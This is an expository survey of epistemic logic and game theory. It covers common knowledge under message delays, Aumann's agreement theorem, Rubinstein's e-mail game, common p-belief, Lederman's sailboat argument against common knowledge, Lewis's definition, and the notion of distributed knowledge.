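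Let ψᵢ be the event chosen for person i. The new definition replaces "i knows φ" with "ψᵢ happens at some time in this history, and whenever it happens i knows φ". Let E_ψ mean that this holds for everyone. Common knowledge is then the weakest solution of X = E_ψ(φ ∧ X), or equivalently all the finite levels of E_ψ together. These two definitions agree again because ψᵢ fixes the occasion on which i must know each level. A message creates common knowledge of its contents between sender and receiver if and only if, whenever the sender sends it, the receiver gets it at some time. When nobody's knowledge changes over time, the new definition is equivalent to the traditional one.

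The new notion is close to eventual common knowledge. If φ is eventual common knowledge, let ψᵢ be the event that i knows both φ and that φ is eventual common knowledge. Each ψᵢ happens at some time, so φ is also common knowledge in the new sense for these events. The converse holds too. The new definition also specifies the occasion on which each person has the knowledge, which is useful when people have to act on it.

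Gonczarowski and Moses illustrate this with a game between two generals, α and β, that runs from time 0 to time 99. An attack has good or bad prospects with equal probability, and α learns which at time 0. β wakes at time 0 or time 1, with equal probability, and knows only how long he has been awake. Messages from α take 50 periods if β woke at 0 and 51 if he woke at 1, while messages from β take 51 and 50 periods respectively. An attack succeeds if the prospects are good, α starts by time 49 and β starts by time 99. Each general receives 1 if the attack succeeds, 0 if neither attacks, and a negative payoff if either attacks and the attack fails.

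Their best strategy is for α to tell β the prospects immediately and attack if they are good, and for β to attack if he receives good news. This always succeeds when the prospects are good. But β always gets the message after being awake for 50 periods, so he never learns when he woke up, and a reply would reach α at time 101 in either case. The prospects therefore never become common knowledge in the traditional sense. When α attacks, β does not yet know the prospects. In the new sense, they are common knowledge between α as she sends the message and β as he receives it. Gray's generals have to attack at the same moment, whereas α and β only have to meet their own deadlines, so this doesn't contradict the result for the generals.

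Their main theorem covers such games with any pattern of delays and any way of learning the prospects, assuming that a failed attack is infinitely bad. Each general passes on everything she has observed, and attacks as soon as she has her part of common knowledge, in the new sense, that the prospects are good and that both generals' events happen before their deadlines. They prove that this strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither general can gain by changing strategy alone. Among strategies that never risk a failed attack, none does better in any circumstances. So the generals can gain from playing if and only if common knowledge of this kind is possible. It is not possible when messages may fail to arrive, and Gonczarowski and Moses think that a definition should not change that, since coordination does fail there.

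### The agreement theorem

A person's prior is the probability she gives an event before she receives any information, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Aumann's *Agreeing to disagree* proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people reached them from quite different information.

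Let μ be the common prior, e the event, and q₁ and q₂ the two posteriors. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual state, and assume that every cell of either partition has positive probability. Since q₁ is common knowledge, agent 1's posterior is q₁ in each of her cells P inside M. Hence

μ(e ∩ P) = q₁ μ(P).

Her cells fill M without overlapping, so adding these equations gives μ(e ∩ M) = q₁ μ(M). The same argument for agent 2 gives μ(e ∩ M) = q₂ μ(M). Since μ(M) is positive, q₁ = q₂.

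Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In the nine-state example, let e = {3,4} and let the actual state be 1. Agent 1's cell is {1,2,3}, so her posterior is 1/3. Agent 2's cell is {1,2,3,4}, so his is 1/2. She knows his posterior because she knows his cell. He knows hers because it would also be 1/3 in state 4, where her cell is {4,5,6}. But he does not know that she knows his posterior, since in state 4 she would think the state might be 5 or 6, where his posterior is 0.

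The proof also relies on assumptions that the statement of the theorem leaves out. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that it must be common knowledge among the agents which prior they share, that each updates it by conditional probability, and that positive introspection holds. Partition models build in all three assumptions. Samet showed in 1990 that negative introspection is unnecessary.

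### How two people reach agreement

If posteriors are not yet common knowledge, the agents can take turns announcing them. Each announcement publicly rules out the states where the speaker would have announced a different posterior. At state 1, the announcements go as follows.

| Step | Announcement | States it excludes | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
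| 2 | Agent 2: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Agent 1: 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Agent 2: 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

Agent 1 would have said 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, none of which is in e, so her first announcement excludes them. Agent 2 would then have said 0 in states 5 and 6, so his announcement of 1/2 excludes those too. Agent 1 now repeats 1/3. In state 4 she would have been certain of e, because 5 and 6 have been excluded, so her repetition excludes 4. Agent 2 is left with {1,2,3} and revises his probability to 1/3.

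Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, prove that this process always ends in agreement when each agent has finitely many cells. Eventually neither agent's announcement excludes any more possibilities. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem applies. Agreement may take a long time: in examples they construct, the agents repeat their conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

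The agents can also agree on a posterior different from the one they would reach by sharing all their information. Suppose there are four equally likely states, with cells {1,2} and {3,4} for one agent, {1,3} and {2,4} for the other, and the event {1,4}. Both agents have posterior 1/2 in every state, so they agree from the start and learn nothing from each other's announcements. Yet if they told each other their cells, they would know the state. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1, announcing posteriors once leads to the same result as sharing the information directly.

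If the announcements take an uncertain time to arrive, the posteriors can become equal without ever becoming common knowledge in the traditional sense. Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of Aumann's theorem for this case, using a new sense of common knowledge. The theorem applies only to events that do not depend on the time, such as an oil field holding a certain amount of oil. It has to exclude "it is raining today" because, if Ann writes on a rainy Monday and Bob reads her letter on a sunny Tuesday, they can have common knowledge, in the new sense, that her posterior for rain today was 1 and his is 0.

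### The electronic mail game

The impossibility of coordinated attack depends on the generals' refusal to take any risk. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a similar failure can occur when players maximise their expected payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his example as a story about dinner. Lizzi and Joanna want to meet at the branch of a restaurant, A or B, where their favourite chef is working. He is at A with probability 0.51 and at B with probability 0.49. Going to B alone is expensive because of the parking. In the table, Lizzi's choice and payoff come first.

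| Choices | Chef at A | Chef at B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A, B | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| B, A | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |

Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer e-mails Joanna. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, and each message gets lost with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost. Rubinstein proved that Lizzi and Joanna both go to A however many messages arrive, although one would expect them to go to B after so many confirmations.

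When the chef is at A, Lizzi never does better by going to B, so suppose she goes to A. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, and she goes there too. Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which had probability ε, or the confirmation did, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is more likely, and in that case Joanna is going to A and Lizzi would get −4 at B. Otherwise Lizzi would get at most 2 at B. Her expected payoff from B is therefore negative, while A gives her 0, so she goes to A.

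Joanna is in the same position if she received the first message but no reply to her confirmation. Her confirmation probably got lost, in which case Lizzi is going to A. The same argument applies to any number of messages. Each can expect only 1.02, the same as without e-mail.

Rubinstein himself found this result hard to reconcile with how people would behave, since after 17 messages both players would surely choose B. Lederman attributes the result to the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he shows that they can coordinate on B after finitely many messages if one of them thinks it sufficiently likely that the other would choose B irrationally.

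### Common p-belief

The e-mail game suggests that many levels of knowledge are a poor approximation to common knowledge. In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better approximation, common p-belief. An agent p-believes an event if she gives it a posterior probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. Common knowledge implies common p-belief for every p.

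In the e-mail game, "the chef is at B" is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Whoever is waiting for a reply thinks her own last message is more likely to have been lost than the reply, so the chain of beliefs fails at the same points as the argument for going to B. If the automatic replies are switched off and Joanna receives the single message, she knows that the chef is at B, and Lizzi assigns probability 1 − ε to Joanna having received it. This makes "the chef is at B" common (1 − ε)-belief. With ε = 0.01, Lizzi's expected payoff from going to B is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, so both can sensibly go there.

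Monderer and Samet also proved an approximate agreement theorem. If two people share a prior and their posteriors for an event e are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, so if one person's posterior is 0.6, the other's lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

The proof resembles Aumann's. Let C be the event that the posteriors q₁ and q₂ are common p-belief. For each agent, take the union of the cells where she gives C a probability of at least p. This union contains all of C, because everyone p-believes C whenever it is true. Her posterior for e is the same, q₁ or q₂, in every one of these cells, so it equals the probability of e given their union. Since C makes up at least a share p of the union's probability, her posterior differs from μ(e | C) by at most 1 − p. The two posteriors are therefore at most 2(1 − p) apart. A slightly more careful estimate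 halves this bound. If m is μ(e | C), both posteriors lie between pm and pm + 1 − p, so they differ by at most 1 − p.

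## Whether people ever have common knowledge, and Lewis's definition from reasons

One objection to common knowledge is that it requires people to know infinitely many things, which the psycholinguist Herbert Clark thought would take an infinitely large mind. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, is not convinced, because people already know infinitely many things. For every number n above zero, for example, he knows that there are not exactly n unicorns. His own objection is that people cannot tell precisely how things look to each other, and that this small ignorance grows with every level of "she knows that he knows".

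A fact is public when it is out in the open between people, as when two friends watch a street carnival together. On a common view, ideal reasoners have common knowledge of whatever is public among them, provided it is also public that they are ideal reasoners. Lederman argues that this view is false, even though it doesn't cover ordinary people.

### The sailboat argument

Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners on a game show, and the hosts have publicly announced this. They can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a randomly chosen one. Each player has a button. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both players press, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who presses pays $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall, so it is surely public that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

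The hosts explain the relevant facts about eyesight to both players together, so on the view being criticized, all three of the argument's premises are common knowledge.

1. Closure: each player knows whatever follows logically from a finite number of things that he or she knows, at least for the sentences used in the argument.
2. No known illusion: if the mast looks r cm tall to a player, that player cannot rule out that it is r cm tall.
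3. Interpersonal ignorance: if the mast looks r cm tall to one player, that player cannot rule out that it looks 3% shorter to the other.

Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. By the third premise, he cannot rule out that it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she could not rule out that it looks about 282 cm tall to him. Roman knows this, so he cannot rule out that she cannot rule out its looking about 282 cm tall to him. Each further step adds a level of knowledge and lowers the height by another 3%.

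| Levels of "everyone knows" | Apparent height they fail to rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 291 cm |
| 2 | 282.3 cm |
| 10 | 221.2 cm |
| 20 | 163.1 cm |
| 36 | 100.2 cm |
| 37 | 97.2 cm |

So 37 levels of mutual knowledge do not rule out that the mast looks 97.2 cm tall to Roman or Columba. By the second premise, 38 levels do not rule out that it really is 97.2 cm tall. Roman and Columba therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, although it is 300 cm tall and in plain view. With an error of 1% instead of 3%, the apparent height would fall below 100 cm after 110 steps.

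### Are the premises true?

Interpersonal ignorance is the most disputed premise. Lederman supposes that people can pick the taller of two masts 80% of the time when their heights differ by 3%, which is roughly what experiments on similar tasks have found. Someone who is right 80% of the time does not know which mast is taller, just as nobody knows that a coin with an 80% chance of heads will land heads. So when the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, he cannot rule out that it is 291 cm tall. He also cannot rule out that Columba sees its height exactly as it is.

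The premise limits only what each player knows about the other's mind. This distinguishes the argument from Williamson's, which implies that people sometimes know things without knowing that they know them. Lederman describes a model in which his premises hold and both players have positive introspection, and he notes that the premises can also hold in a model with partitions. Rejecting partitions therefore does not answer the argument, although they are doubtful for perception. Someone who cannot tell 300 cm from 291 cm, or 291 cm from 282 cm, may still be able to tell 300 cm from 282 cm.

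Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, suspects that Lederman's argument is a sorites paradox, like the argument that a single grain is a heap because taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. He points out that similar steps would show that a mast that looks one height to a person also looks every other height to her. But the premises of a sorites contradict the plain facts, and Lederman's model shows that his premises are consistent with the mast looking 300 cm tall to both players.

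Thomason also gives a version without this flaw. Two people each receive a whole number, 2 for one and 3 for the other, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. The person with 3 thinks the other may have 4. Someone with 4 would think the other may have 5, and so on, so no upper limit on the numbers is common knowledge. Thomason answers that people often form common *beliefs* by default. They assume that others take for granted what they do, unless something seems abnormal. The two people might settle on 10 as a limit because it is a round number. This is a plausible account of how people behave, but it concerns beliefs adopted for a practical purpose and does not show that anyone has common knowledge.

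Closure is harder to reject, because the argument does not require logical omniscience. But those who equate belief with high probability reject it, since two claims can each be probable when their conjunction is not. Lederman replies that a similar argument works against common p-belief if the facts about eyesight are commonly certain, and that the results that make common p-belief look useful also assume a good deal of common certainty.

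The argument also extends beyond heights. If width, shape and colour vary too, then after enough steps the players cannot rule out that the boat is a piece of canvas on a pole. After more steps, they cannot rule out that Roman is a rock. Rocks know nothing, so one level further up the players have no shared knowledge of anything. Lederman admits that this does not prove that people never have common knowledge. The argument requires precise facts about the limits of all their senses to be public, and such facts rarely are.

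A simpler worry, which does not depend on perception, starts from the fact that whenever something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. So if Ann cannot rule out that Bob was distracted for a moment, what they heard together is not common knowledge between them. How often this happens depends on how strictly we read "rule out". If people may ignore far-fetched possibilities, Ann and Bob may still have common knowledge.

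### Do people need it?

The philosopher Dan Greco holds that if arguments like this are sound, we must give up explanations in linguistics and economics that appeal to common knowledge. Lederman's dissertation, also called *Uncommon Knowledge*, explains why common knowledge is defended this way. Nobody consciously thinks through infinitely many levels, so defenders must argue that common knowledge is part of the best explanation of what people do. Lederman thinks there are better explanations.

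Roman should press his button if he knows that Columba will press hers. Even if the payoffs, the height and the players' rationality were all common knowledge, he might not know this, and both might leave their buttons alone, since pressing alone costs $100. But Roman can use experience to predict what Columba will do. When it is obvious that some combination of actions would be best for everyone, people usually do their part. For example, they avoid bumping into each other on the street, and they don't drop the soup as they pass it. Roman can draw on such experience much as people predict which way an unfamiliar doorknob will turn, without being able to say exactly how they do it.

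Lederman suggests that the players may simply rely on having looked at the boat and then checked that the other was looking too. If they need some knowledge about knowledge, perhaps four levels would be enough, and the sailboat argument does not cast doubt on their having that many. He concedes that working out the details of this explanation requires empirical work.

In some games, common knowledge even makes people worse off. Suppose two players each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets an extra $10, unless they tie. If it were common knowledge what each would name, at least one of them would name 0, because otherwise someone could gain by undercutting the other. Players who have to guess each other's number may both do much better.

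### Common knowledge for ideal people only

Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, agrees that ordinary people lack common knowledge but wants to keep the theories that use it. He says these theories describe ideally rational people, who do have it. Interpersonal ignorance must then be false of them. For example, when the mast looks 300 cm tall to one of them, she knows that it does not look 291 cm tall to the other. They also never publicly disagree, as Aumann's theorem requires of people with a common prior.

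Such people are very unlike us. Sbardolini rejects Williamson's comparison of common knowledge to a frictionless plane, a harmless simplification. As friction decreases, a sliding object travels further, so the frictionless case is a good approximation. But in the electronic mail game, extra levels of knowledge bring the players no closer to choosing B, and only common knowledge makes a difference. He prefers to compare common knowledge to the assumption of infinitely many molecules, which physicists use to model boiling water. On his account, models with common knowledge do not predict our behaviour, but they help us understand collective rationality.

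This saves the theories only through a very strong idealization. Roman and Columba already reason ideally, and better reasoning does not tell anyone how a mast looks to someone else. Sbardolini's ideal people would need something closer to telepathy. The e-mail game also supports this defence less than it seems to, because common p-belief approximates common knowledge in that game even though finite levels of mutual knowledge do not.

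Others give up the iterated definition. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, proposes that a group commonly knows something when its members are united in a single state of mind whose content must be true, and that signals such as eye contact help to unite them. Lewis had offered another alternative long before.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis defined common knowledge without using the word "know". On his definition, φ is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that:

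1. Everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone in the group that everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to everyone in the group that φ.

A *indicates* φ to a person if having reason to believe that A holds would give her reason to believe φ. In the sailboat case, A might be that both players can plainly see the boat and each other, and φ might be that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

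These clauses alone do not produce higher levels. Roman may have reason to believe that Columba has reason to believe A, but he also needs to know what she would conclude from it. If he thinks she suspects the hosts of using trick mirrors, he has no reason to believe that she has reason to believe φ. Lewis therefore assumed that people share standards of reasoning, including common sense and rules for learning from experience as well as logic. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, use a version of this assumption due to Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden. Write Rᵢ for "i has reason to believe". For any people i and j and any proposition χ:

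if Rᵢ(A) implies Rᵢ(χ), then RᵢRⱼ(A) implies RᵢRⱼ(χ).

The hierarchy then follows step by step.

1. By clause 1, everyone has reason to believe A, so by clause 3 everyone has reason to believe φ.
2. By clause 2, everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe A. Taking φ as χ, shared standards imply that everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe φ.
3. A therefore indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe φ. Taking this new proposition as χ gives the third level, and the same step can be repeated for any number of levels.

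The result is a hierarchy of reasons, not of knowledge or even belief, because people can have a reason to believe something without ever thinking about it. This is why ordinary people can have the whole infinite hierarchy. Reasons can also be misleading. If the mast were a hologram, the players could have reason to believe that it was taller than 100 cm, but they could not know it. A reason also need not rule out every alternative. According to Bozdag and Roy, there is evidence that Lewis later thought "common knowledge" was the wrong name for what he had defined.

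### Does Lewis's notion survive the sailboat?

Lederman includes Lewis among those he argues against, because Lewis's definition is supposed to yield ordinary common knowledge for ideal reasoners. Bozdag and Roy accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in the iterated sense, but argue that the height of the mast is still public because it is common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall. He also has reason to believe that if it is 290 cm tall, Columba has reason to believe that it is between 280 and 300 cm. But he has no reason to believe that it is 290 cm tall, so he cannot conclude that Columba has reason to believe this. The chain of possibilities can continue below 100 cm without giving anyone a reason to believe that the mast is that short.

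To show that this is consistent, Bozdag and Roy build a model in which each agent ranks worlds by plausibility. Knowledge works as in any possible-worlds model, and an agent has reason to believe whatever is true in the most plausible worlds she has not ruled out. In the central world, the mast is 300 cm tall. Each player also leaves open worlds where it is 290 or 310 cm tall, but these are less plausible. In the 290 cm world that Roman leaves open, Columba leaves open 280 and 300 cm, and so on outwards. Bozdag and Roy call this structure a butterfly. They build one for every possible height, and its central world determines what the players have reason to believe if the mast is that tall.

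They prove that, at the central 300 cm world:

- both players know that the mast is 290, 300 or 310 cm tall;
- at every level of the hierarchy, they have reason to believe that it is one of these heights, and therefore that it is taller than 100 cm;
- for every height k, they have reason at every level to believe that, if the mast is k cm tall, each of them has reason to believe that it is;
- it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, because a chain of 20 steps leads to a world where it is exactly 100 cm tall.

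So an endless hierarchy of reasons can exist without common knowledge. The centre of the butterfly and the worlds next to it represent the players' shared surroundings, Lewis's state of affairs A. But the model does not explicitly show that A meets Lewis's conditions, and Bozdag and Roy do not offer it as a general theory of reasons. It also rests on the generous assumption that, whatever the mast's height, both players have reason to believe that it is exactly that height.

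Real observers' best estimates differ by a few centimetres. This matters because Lederman holds that his premises are just as plausible with "justifiedly believes" in place of "knows". If Roman has no good reason to deny that the mast looks 291 cm tall to Columba, and this limit on their reasons is public, the same argument shows that the hierarchy of reasons also stops at some level. To resist it, a defender of Lewis has to say that Roman has reason to believe that the mast looks the same height to Columba as to him, even though he cannot rule out a small difference.

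## Distributed knowledge: what a group could learn by pooling

Suppose three computer scientists are working on the same theorem. Each has proved one lemma, and the theorem follows from the three lemmas together. None of them knows that the theorem is true, but they would if they combined their results. Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, in *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, use this example to introduce distributed knowledge, then argue that the standard definition does not quite capture it. Similar ideas also appeared outside logic, and Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026), in *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, mention "impersonal knowledge", "undiscovered public knowledge" and a pamphlet against central economic planning.

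### Intersection and the common refinement

On the standard definition, a group has distributed knowledge of whatever is true in every world that no member can rule out. If Pᵢ(s) is the set of states accessible to agent i from s, then

D(e) = {s : P₁(s) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ(s) ⊆ e}.

If even one member can rule out a world, the group can. When every agent has a partition, the group's cells are the nonempty intersections of one cell from each agent's partition. These cells form a common refinement, a partition in which each cell lies inside a cell of every agent's partition. It is the coarsest one, because each cell of any other common refinement must lie inside one of these intersections. Economists call it the join. Common knowledge depends on the meet, which is the finest common coarsening.

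In the nine-state example, the overlaps are as follows.

| | Agent 2: {1,2,3,4} | Agent 2: {5,6,7,8} | Agent 2: {9} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Agent 1: {4,5,6} | {4} | {5,6} | ∅ |
| Agent 1: {7,8,9} | ∅ | {7,8} | {9} |

The refinement is {1,2,3}, {4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {9}. At state 4, agent 1 knows that the state is 4, 5 or 6, and agent 2 knows that it is at most 4. They can identify the state only by pooling what they know. At state 1, pooling gives {1,2,3}, which agent 1 already knows. These same two agents have common knowledge only of the event that contains every state.

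Baltag and Smets (2025) give an example in *Comparing Knowledge*. A closed box contains a penny and a quarter. Ann learns which side of the penny is up, Bob learns which side of the quarter is up, and Carol learns whether both coins show the same side. None of them knows how both coins lie, but any two people could work it out by pooling what they know, and the third person's information would add nothing.

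### The axioms

Write D_G for the distributed knowledge of group G. For agents with partitions, we add these axioms to the usual ones for K.

| Principle | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Closure | (D_G φ ∧ D_G(φ → ψ)) → D_G ψ |
| Truth | D_G φ → φ |
| Negative introspection | ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ |
| One-member groups | D_G φ ↔ K_i φ, if i is the only member of G |
| Group monotonicity | D_G φ → D_H φ, if H includes all of G |

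Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) state in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* that these axioms are enough to prove every sentence about K and D that is true in all partition models. Positive introspection follows from them.

Unlike common knowledge, distributed knowledge (D) needs no induction rule. Group monotonicity ensures that the group's relation lies inside the intersection of the members' relations, but no axiom guarantees that the two are equal. This makes completeness harder to prove, because the standard method of building a model from the axioms produces one in which the group's relation can be smaller than the intersection.

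The axioms also justify the computer scientists' reasoning. Suppose that ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ₃ together imply φ, and that each scientist knows a different one of the three. The group then has distributed knowledge of all three by group monotonicity, and of φ by closure. Whatever follows from the members' separate knowledge is therefore distributed knowledge, but a group can also have distributed knowledge that does not follow from what its members know separately.

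### Information without words

The box of coins shows why if we leave Carol out and suppose that the language has only one basic sentence, "the coins match". We can still talk about what Ann and Bob know, but we have no sentence for "the penny is heads up". This gives a four-world model, which *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (Roelofsen 2005) uses without the coins. In the table, HT means that the penny is heads up and the quarter tails up.

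| Actual world | Do the coins match? | Ann leaves open | Bob leaves open | Both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | yes | HH, HT | HH, TH | HH |
| HT | no | HH, HT | HT, TT | HT |
| TH | no | TH, TT | HH, TH | TH |
| TT | yes | TH, TT | HT, TT | TT |

At HH it is distributed knowledge that the coins match, because HH is the only world that both Ann and Bob consider possible. A second model has just two worlds, one where the coins match and one where they do not, and neither Ann nor Bob can tell the two worlds apart. In this model it is never distributed knowledge that the coins match.

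Yet no sentence about what Ann and Bob know can distinguish HH from the matching world in the small model. In every world of both models, Ann and Bob each consider possible one world where the coins match and one where they do not. If a sentence φ has a single truth value across all the matching worlds, and a single truth value across all the non-matching worlds, then "Ann knows φ" has the same truth value everywhere. By induction, every sentence built from "the coins match" with "not", "and" and the K operators has the same truth value in all the matching worlds. No such sentence can mean that the match is distributed knowledge, so D is not definable from K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-definability of distributed and common knowledge* has a similar proof.

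Worlds related in this way are bisimilar, meaning they agree on the basic facts and every step an agent can take from one has a matching step from the other. Bisimilar worlds also agree about common knowledge, so adding C to the language does not make D definable either, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out.

### The full-communication definition

Van der Hoek and colleagues think a group should count as knowing something only if its members could establish it by communicating. On the full-communication definition, φ is distributed knowledge when it follows logically from the set of all sentences that at least one member knows. These sentences may be about what individuals know, but not about distributed knowledge.

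This definition is at least as strict as intersection. A sentence that one member knows is true in every world she leaves open, so it is true in every world that all the members leave open, and so is anything that follows from such sentences. The box of coins shows that the definition is sometimes stricter. At HH, Ann and Bob each know only the sentences that are true in all four worlds. Those sentences are also true at HT, where the coins do not match, so they do not entail that the coins match. Ann can rule out TH, but she has no sentence that would tell Bob this.

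The two definitions agree if the model is finite and every world has a sentence that is true there and nowhere else, as van der Hoek and colleagues proved. The box meets this condition once the language can describe each coin. Roelofsen gives a more general condition with two parts:

- The model is *tight*: if everything an agent knows is true in some world, she leaves that world open.
- The model is *saturated*: if a set of sentences is consistent with everything an agent knows, she leaves open a world where they are all true.

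Suppose φ does not follow from what the members know. Then the sentences they know, taken together, are consistent with ¬φ. By saturation, some member leaves open a world where those sentences and ¬φ are all true, and by tightness every other member leaves it open too. So φ is not distributed knowledge by intersection either. The box is saturated but not tight, because Ann rules out TH at HH even though everything she knows at HH is also true at TH.

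Some researchers avoid the conflict by allowing only models without bisimilar worlds. Merging the bisimilar worlds in the box example produces the two-world model, where the match is not distributed knowledge. But merging them removes the fact that Ann has seen one coin and Bob the other. If Ann and Bob could open the box and point, they would learn that the coins match, however limited their language. Intersection is therefore the better measure of the information a group has, while full communication is the better measure of what its members can tell each other in a particular language.

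The conflict does not arise for economists, because they work with events instead of sentences. At state s, agent i knows the event Pᵢ(s), and if every member tells the others their event, the group is left with exactly the intersection of these events. Even then, the intersection can differ from what the group learns by communicating if agents do not fully know what they themselves do and do not know. In some models that treat knowledge as a local state, a group knows more than its members' pooled knowledge.

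### Twelve kinds of sharing

Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, define twelve versions of distributed knowledge by varying four things:

- whether the members share sentences, or share their information directly in some other way;
- whether each member contributes a single sentence or a possibly infinite set of them;
- whether they all speak at once, take turns through an ordinary infinite sequence of steps, or take turns through a sequence that can continue after infinitely many steps;
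- whether everybody has to learn φ or just one member.

Some combinations make no sense. For example, sharing information directly involves no sentences to count or order. The remaining twelve fall into five classes of equivalent definitions. In the table, each class implies the one below it, but not the other way round.

| What the members share | Order | Who must learn φ | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
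| One sentence each | At once or in turn | One or all | 4 |
| Sets of sentences | At once or in an ordinary sequence | All | 2 |
| Sets of sentences | At once or in an ordinary sequence | One | 2 |
| Sets of sentences | In a sequence of any length | One or all | 2 |
| Their information, directly | Not applicable | One or all | 2 |

The bottom row is the intersection definition, and the top row is equivalent to full communication. The order in which members speak makes no difference in the top row because they can state conditionals. If Ann knows p and Bob knows that p implies q, Bob can say "q" only after Ann has said "p", but he can say "if p, then q" at the start, which is just as useful. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether one member learns φ or all do. If the other members' statements would together show Bob that φ is true, he already knows that they imply φ, so he can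 add this to his own statement and everybody learns φ.

A group can sometimes learn more if each member can share infinitely many sentences instead of just one. Suppose Ann sees an infinite row of coins, Bob sees another, and both know that a lamp is on if and only if the rows match at every position. All the coins are tails up, so the lamp is on. If Ann and Bob each list the state of every coin, both learn that the lamp is on. They can't learn this from a single sentence each, because a sentence mentions only finitely many coins, and the rows might differ at a position beyond those mentioned.

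Now suppose that the lamp depends on whether the number of mismatches is odd or even, and that only Bob knows which of the two turns it on. When Ann lists her coins, Bob learns that the lamp is on. He cannot tell Ann the rule, because no sentence of the language expresses it. He could say "the lamp is on" after she finishes, but an ordinary infinite sequence has no step after all the others. In a longer sequence he could say it at the next step, which is why, in the fourth row of the table, everyone succeeds if one member does.

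All these examples need infinitely many worlds. In a finite model, some finite part of an infinite list rules out the same worlds as the whole list, so the first four classes coincide. The difference between sharing sentences and sharing information directly remains, as the box of coins example shows.

### Sharing claims about distributed knowledge

Under the definitions based on sentences, members cannot share claims about distributed knowledge itself. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that without this restriction, such a definition would be circular and would sometimes fail to determine what is distributed knowledge. Their proof uses a model with six worlds. In the following version, p is true at s₁, s₂ and s₃ and false at t₁, t₂ and t₃.

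| | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ann | {s₁,t₁}, {s₂,t₂}, {s₃,t₃} |
| Bob | {s₁,s₂,t₁}, {s₃,t₂,t₃} |

The actual world is s₂. First assume that p is distributed knowledge at s₂ and nowhere else. Ann can then say truthfully, "For all I know, p is distributed knowledge between us." Her statement is true only at s₂ and t₂. Bob can truthfully say the same, and his statement is true only at s₁, s₂ and t₁. Both statements are true only at s₂, where p is true, so p is distributed knowledge at s₂, as we assumed.

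If we instead assume that p is not distributed knowledge anywhere, the agents know only sentences that are true everywhere, as in the box of coins, because each agent always leaves open a world where p is true and one where it is false. Sharing those sentences does not establish p, so p is not distributed knowledge, as assumed. Both assumptions are therefore consistent with the definition. The intersection definition avoids this problem because it depends only on the relations, and it makes p distributed knowledge at s₂.

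### Moore sentences

Even when language is not an obstacle, some distributed knowledge can never become common knowledge. Suppose that p is true, Bob knows p, and Ann knows that she does not know p. Then "p is true and Ann does not know it" is distributed knowledge between them. Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Ann can never know that the sentence is true. If she did, she would know p, but the sentence would also have to be true, so she would not know p. When Bob tells her the sentence, she learns p and the sentence becomes false.

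Ågotnes and Wáng conclude that it is a mistake to explain distributed knowledge as what the members would know after communicating. D_G φ means that the members' combined information shows that φ was true *before* they communicated. An outsider who learned everything the members know could know the Moore sentence without making it false.

The problem concerns sentences, not events. At state 4 in the nine-state example, the event {4} is distributed knowledge. The sentence "The state is 4 and agent 1 does not know it" is true at state 4 and nowhere else. If the agents share their cells, {4} becomes common knowledge, and so does the fact that the sentence was true before they talked.

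### What holds after sharing

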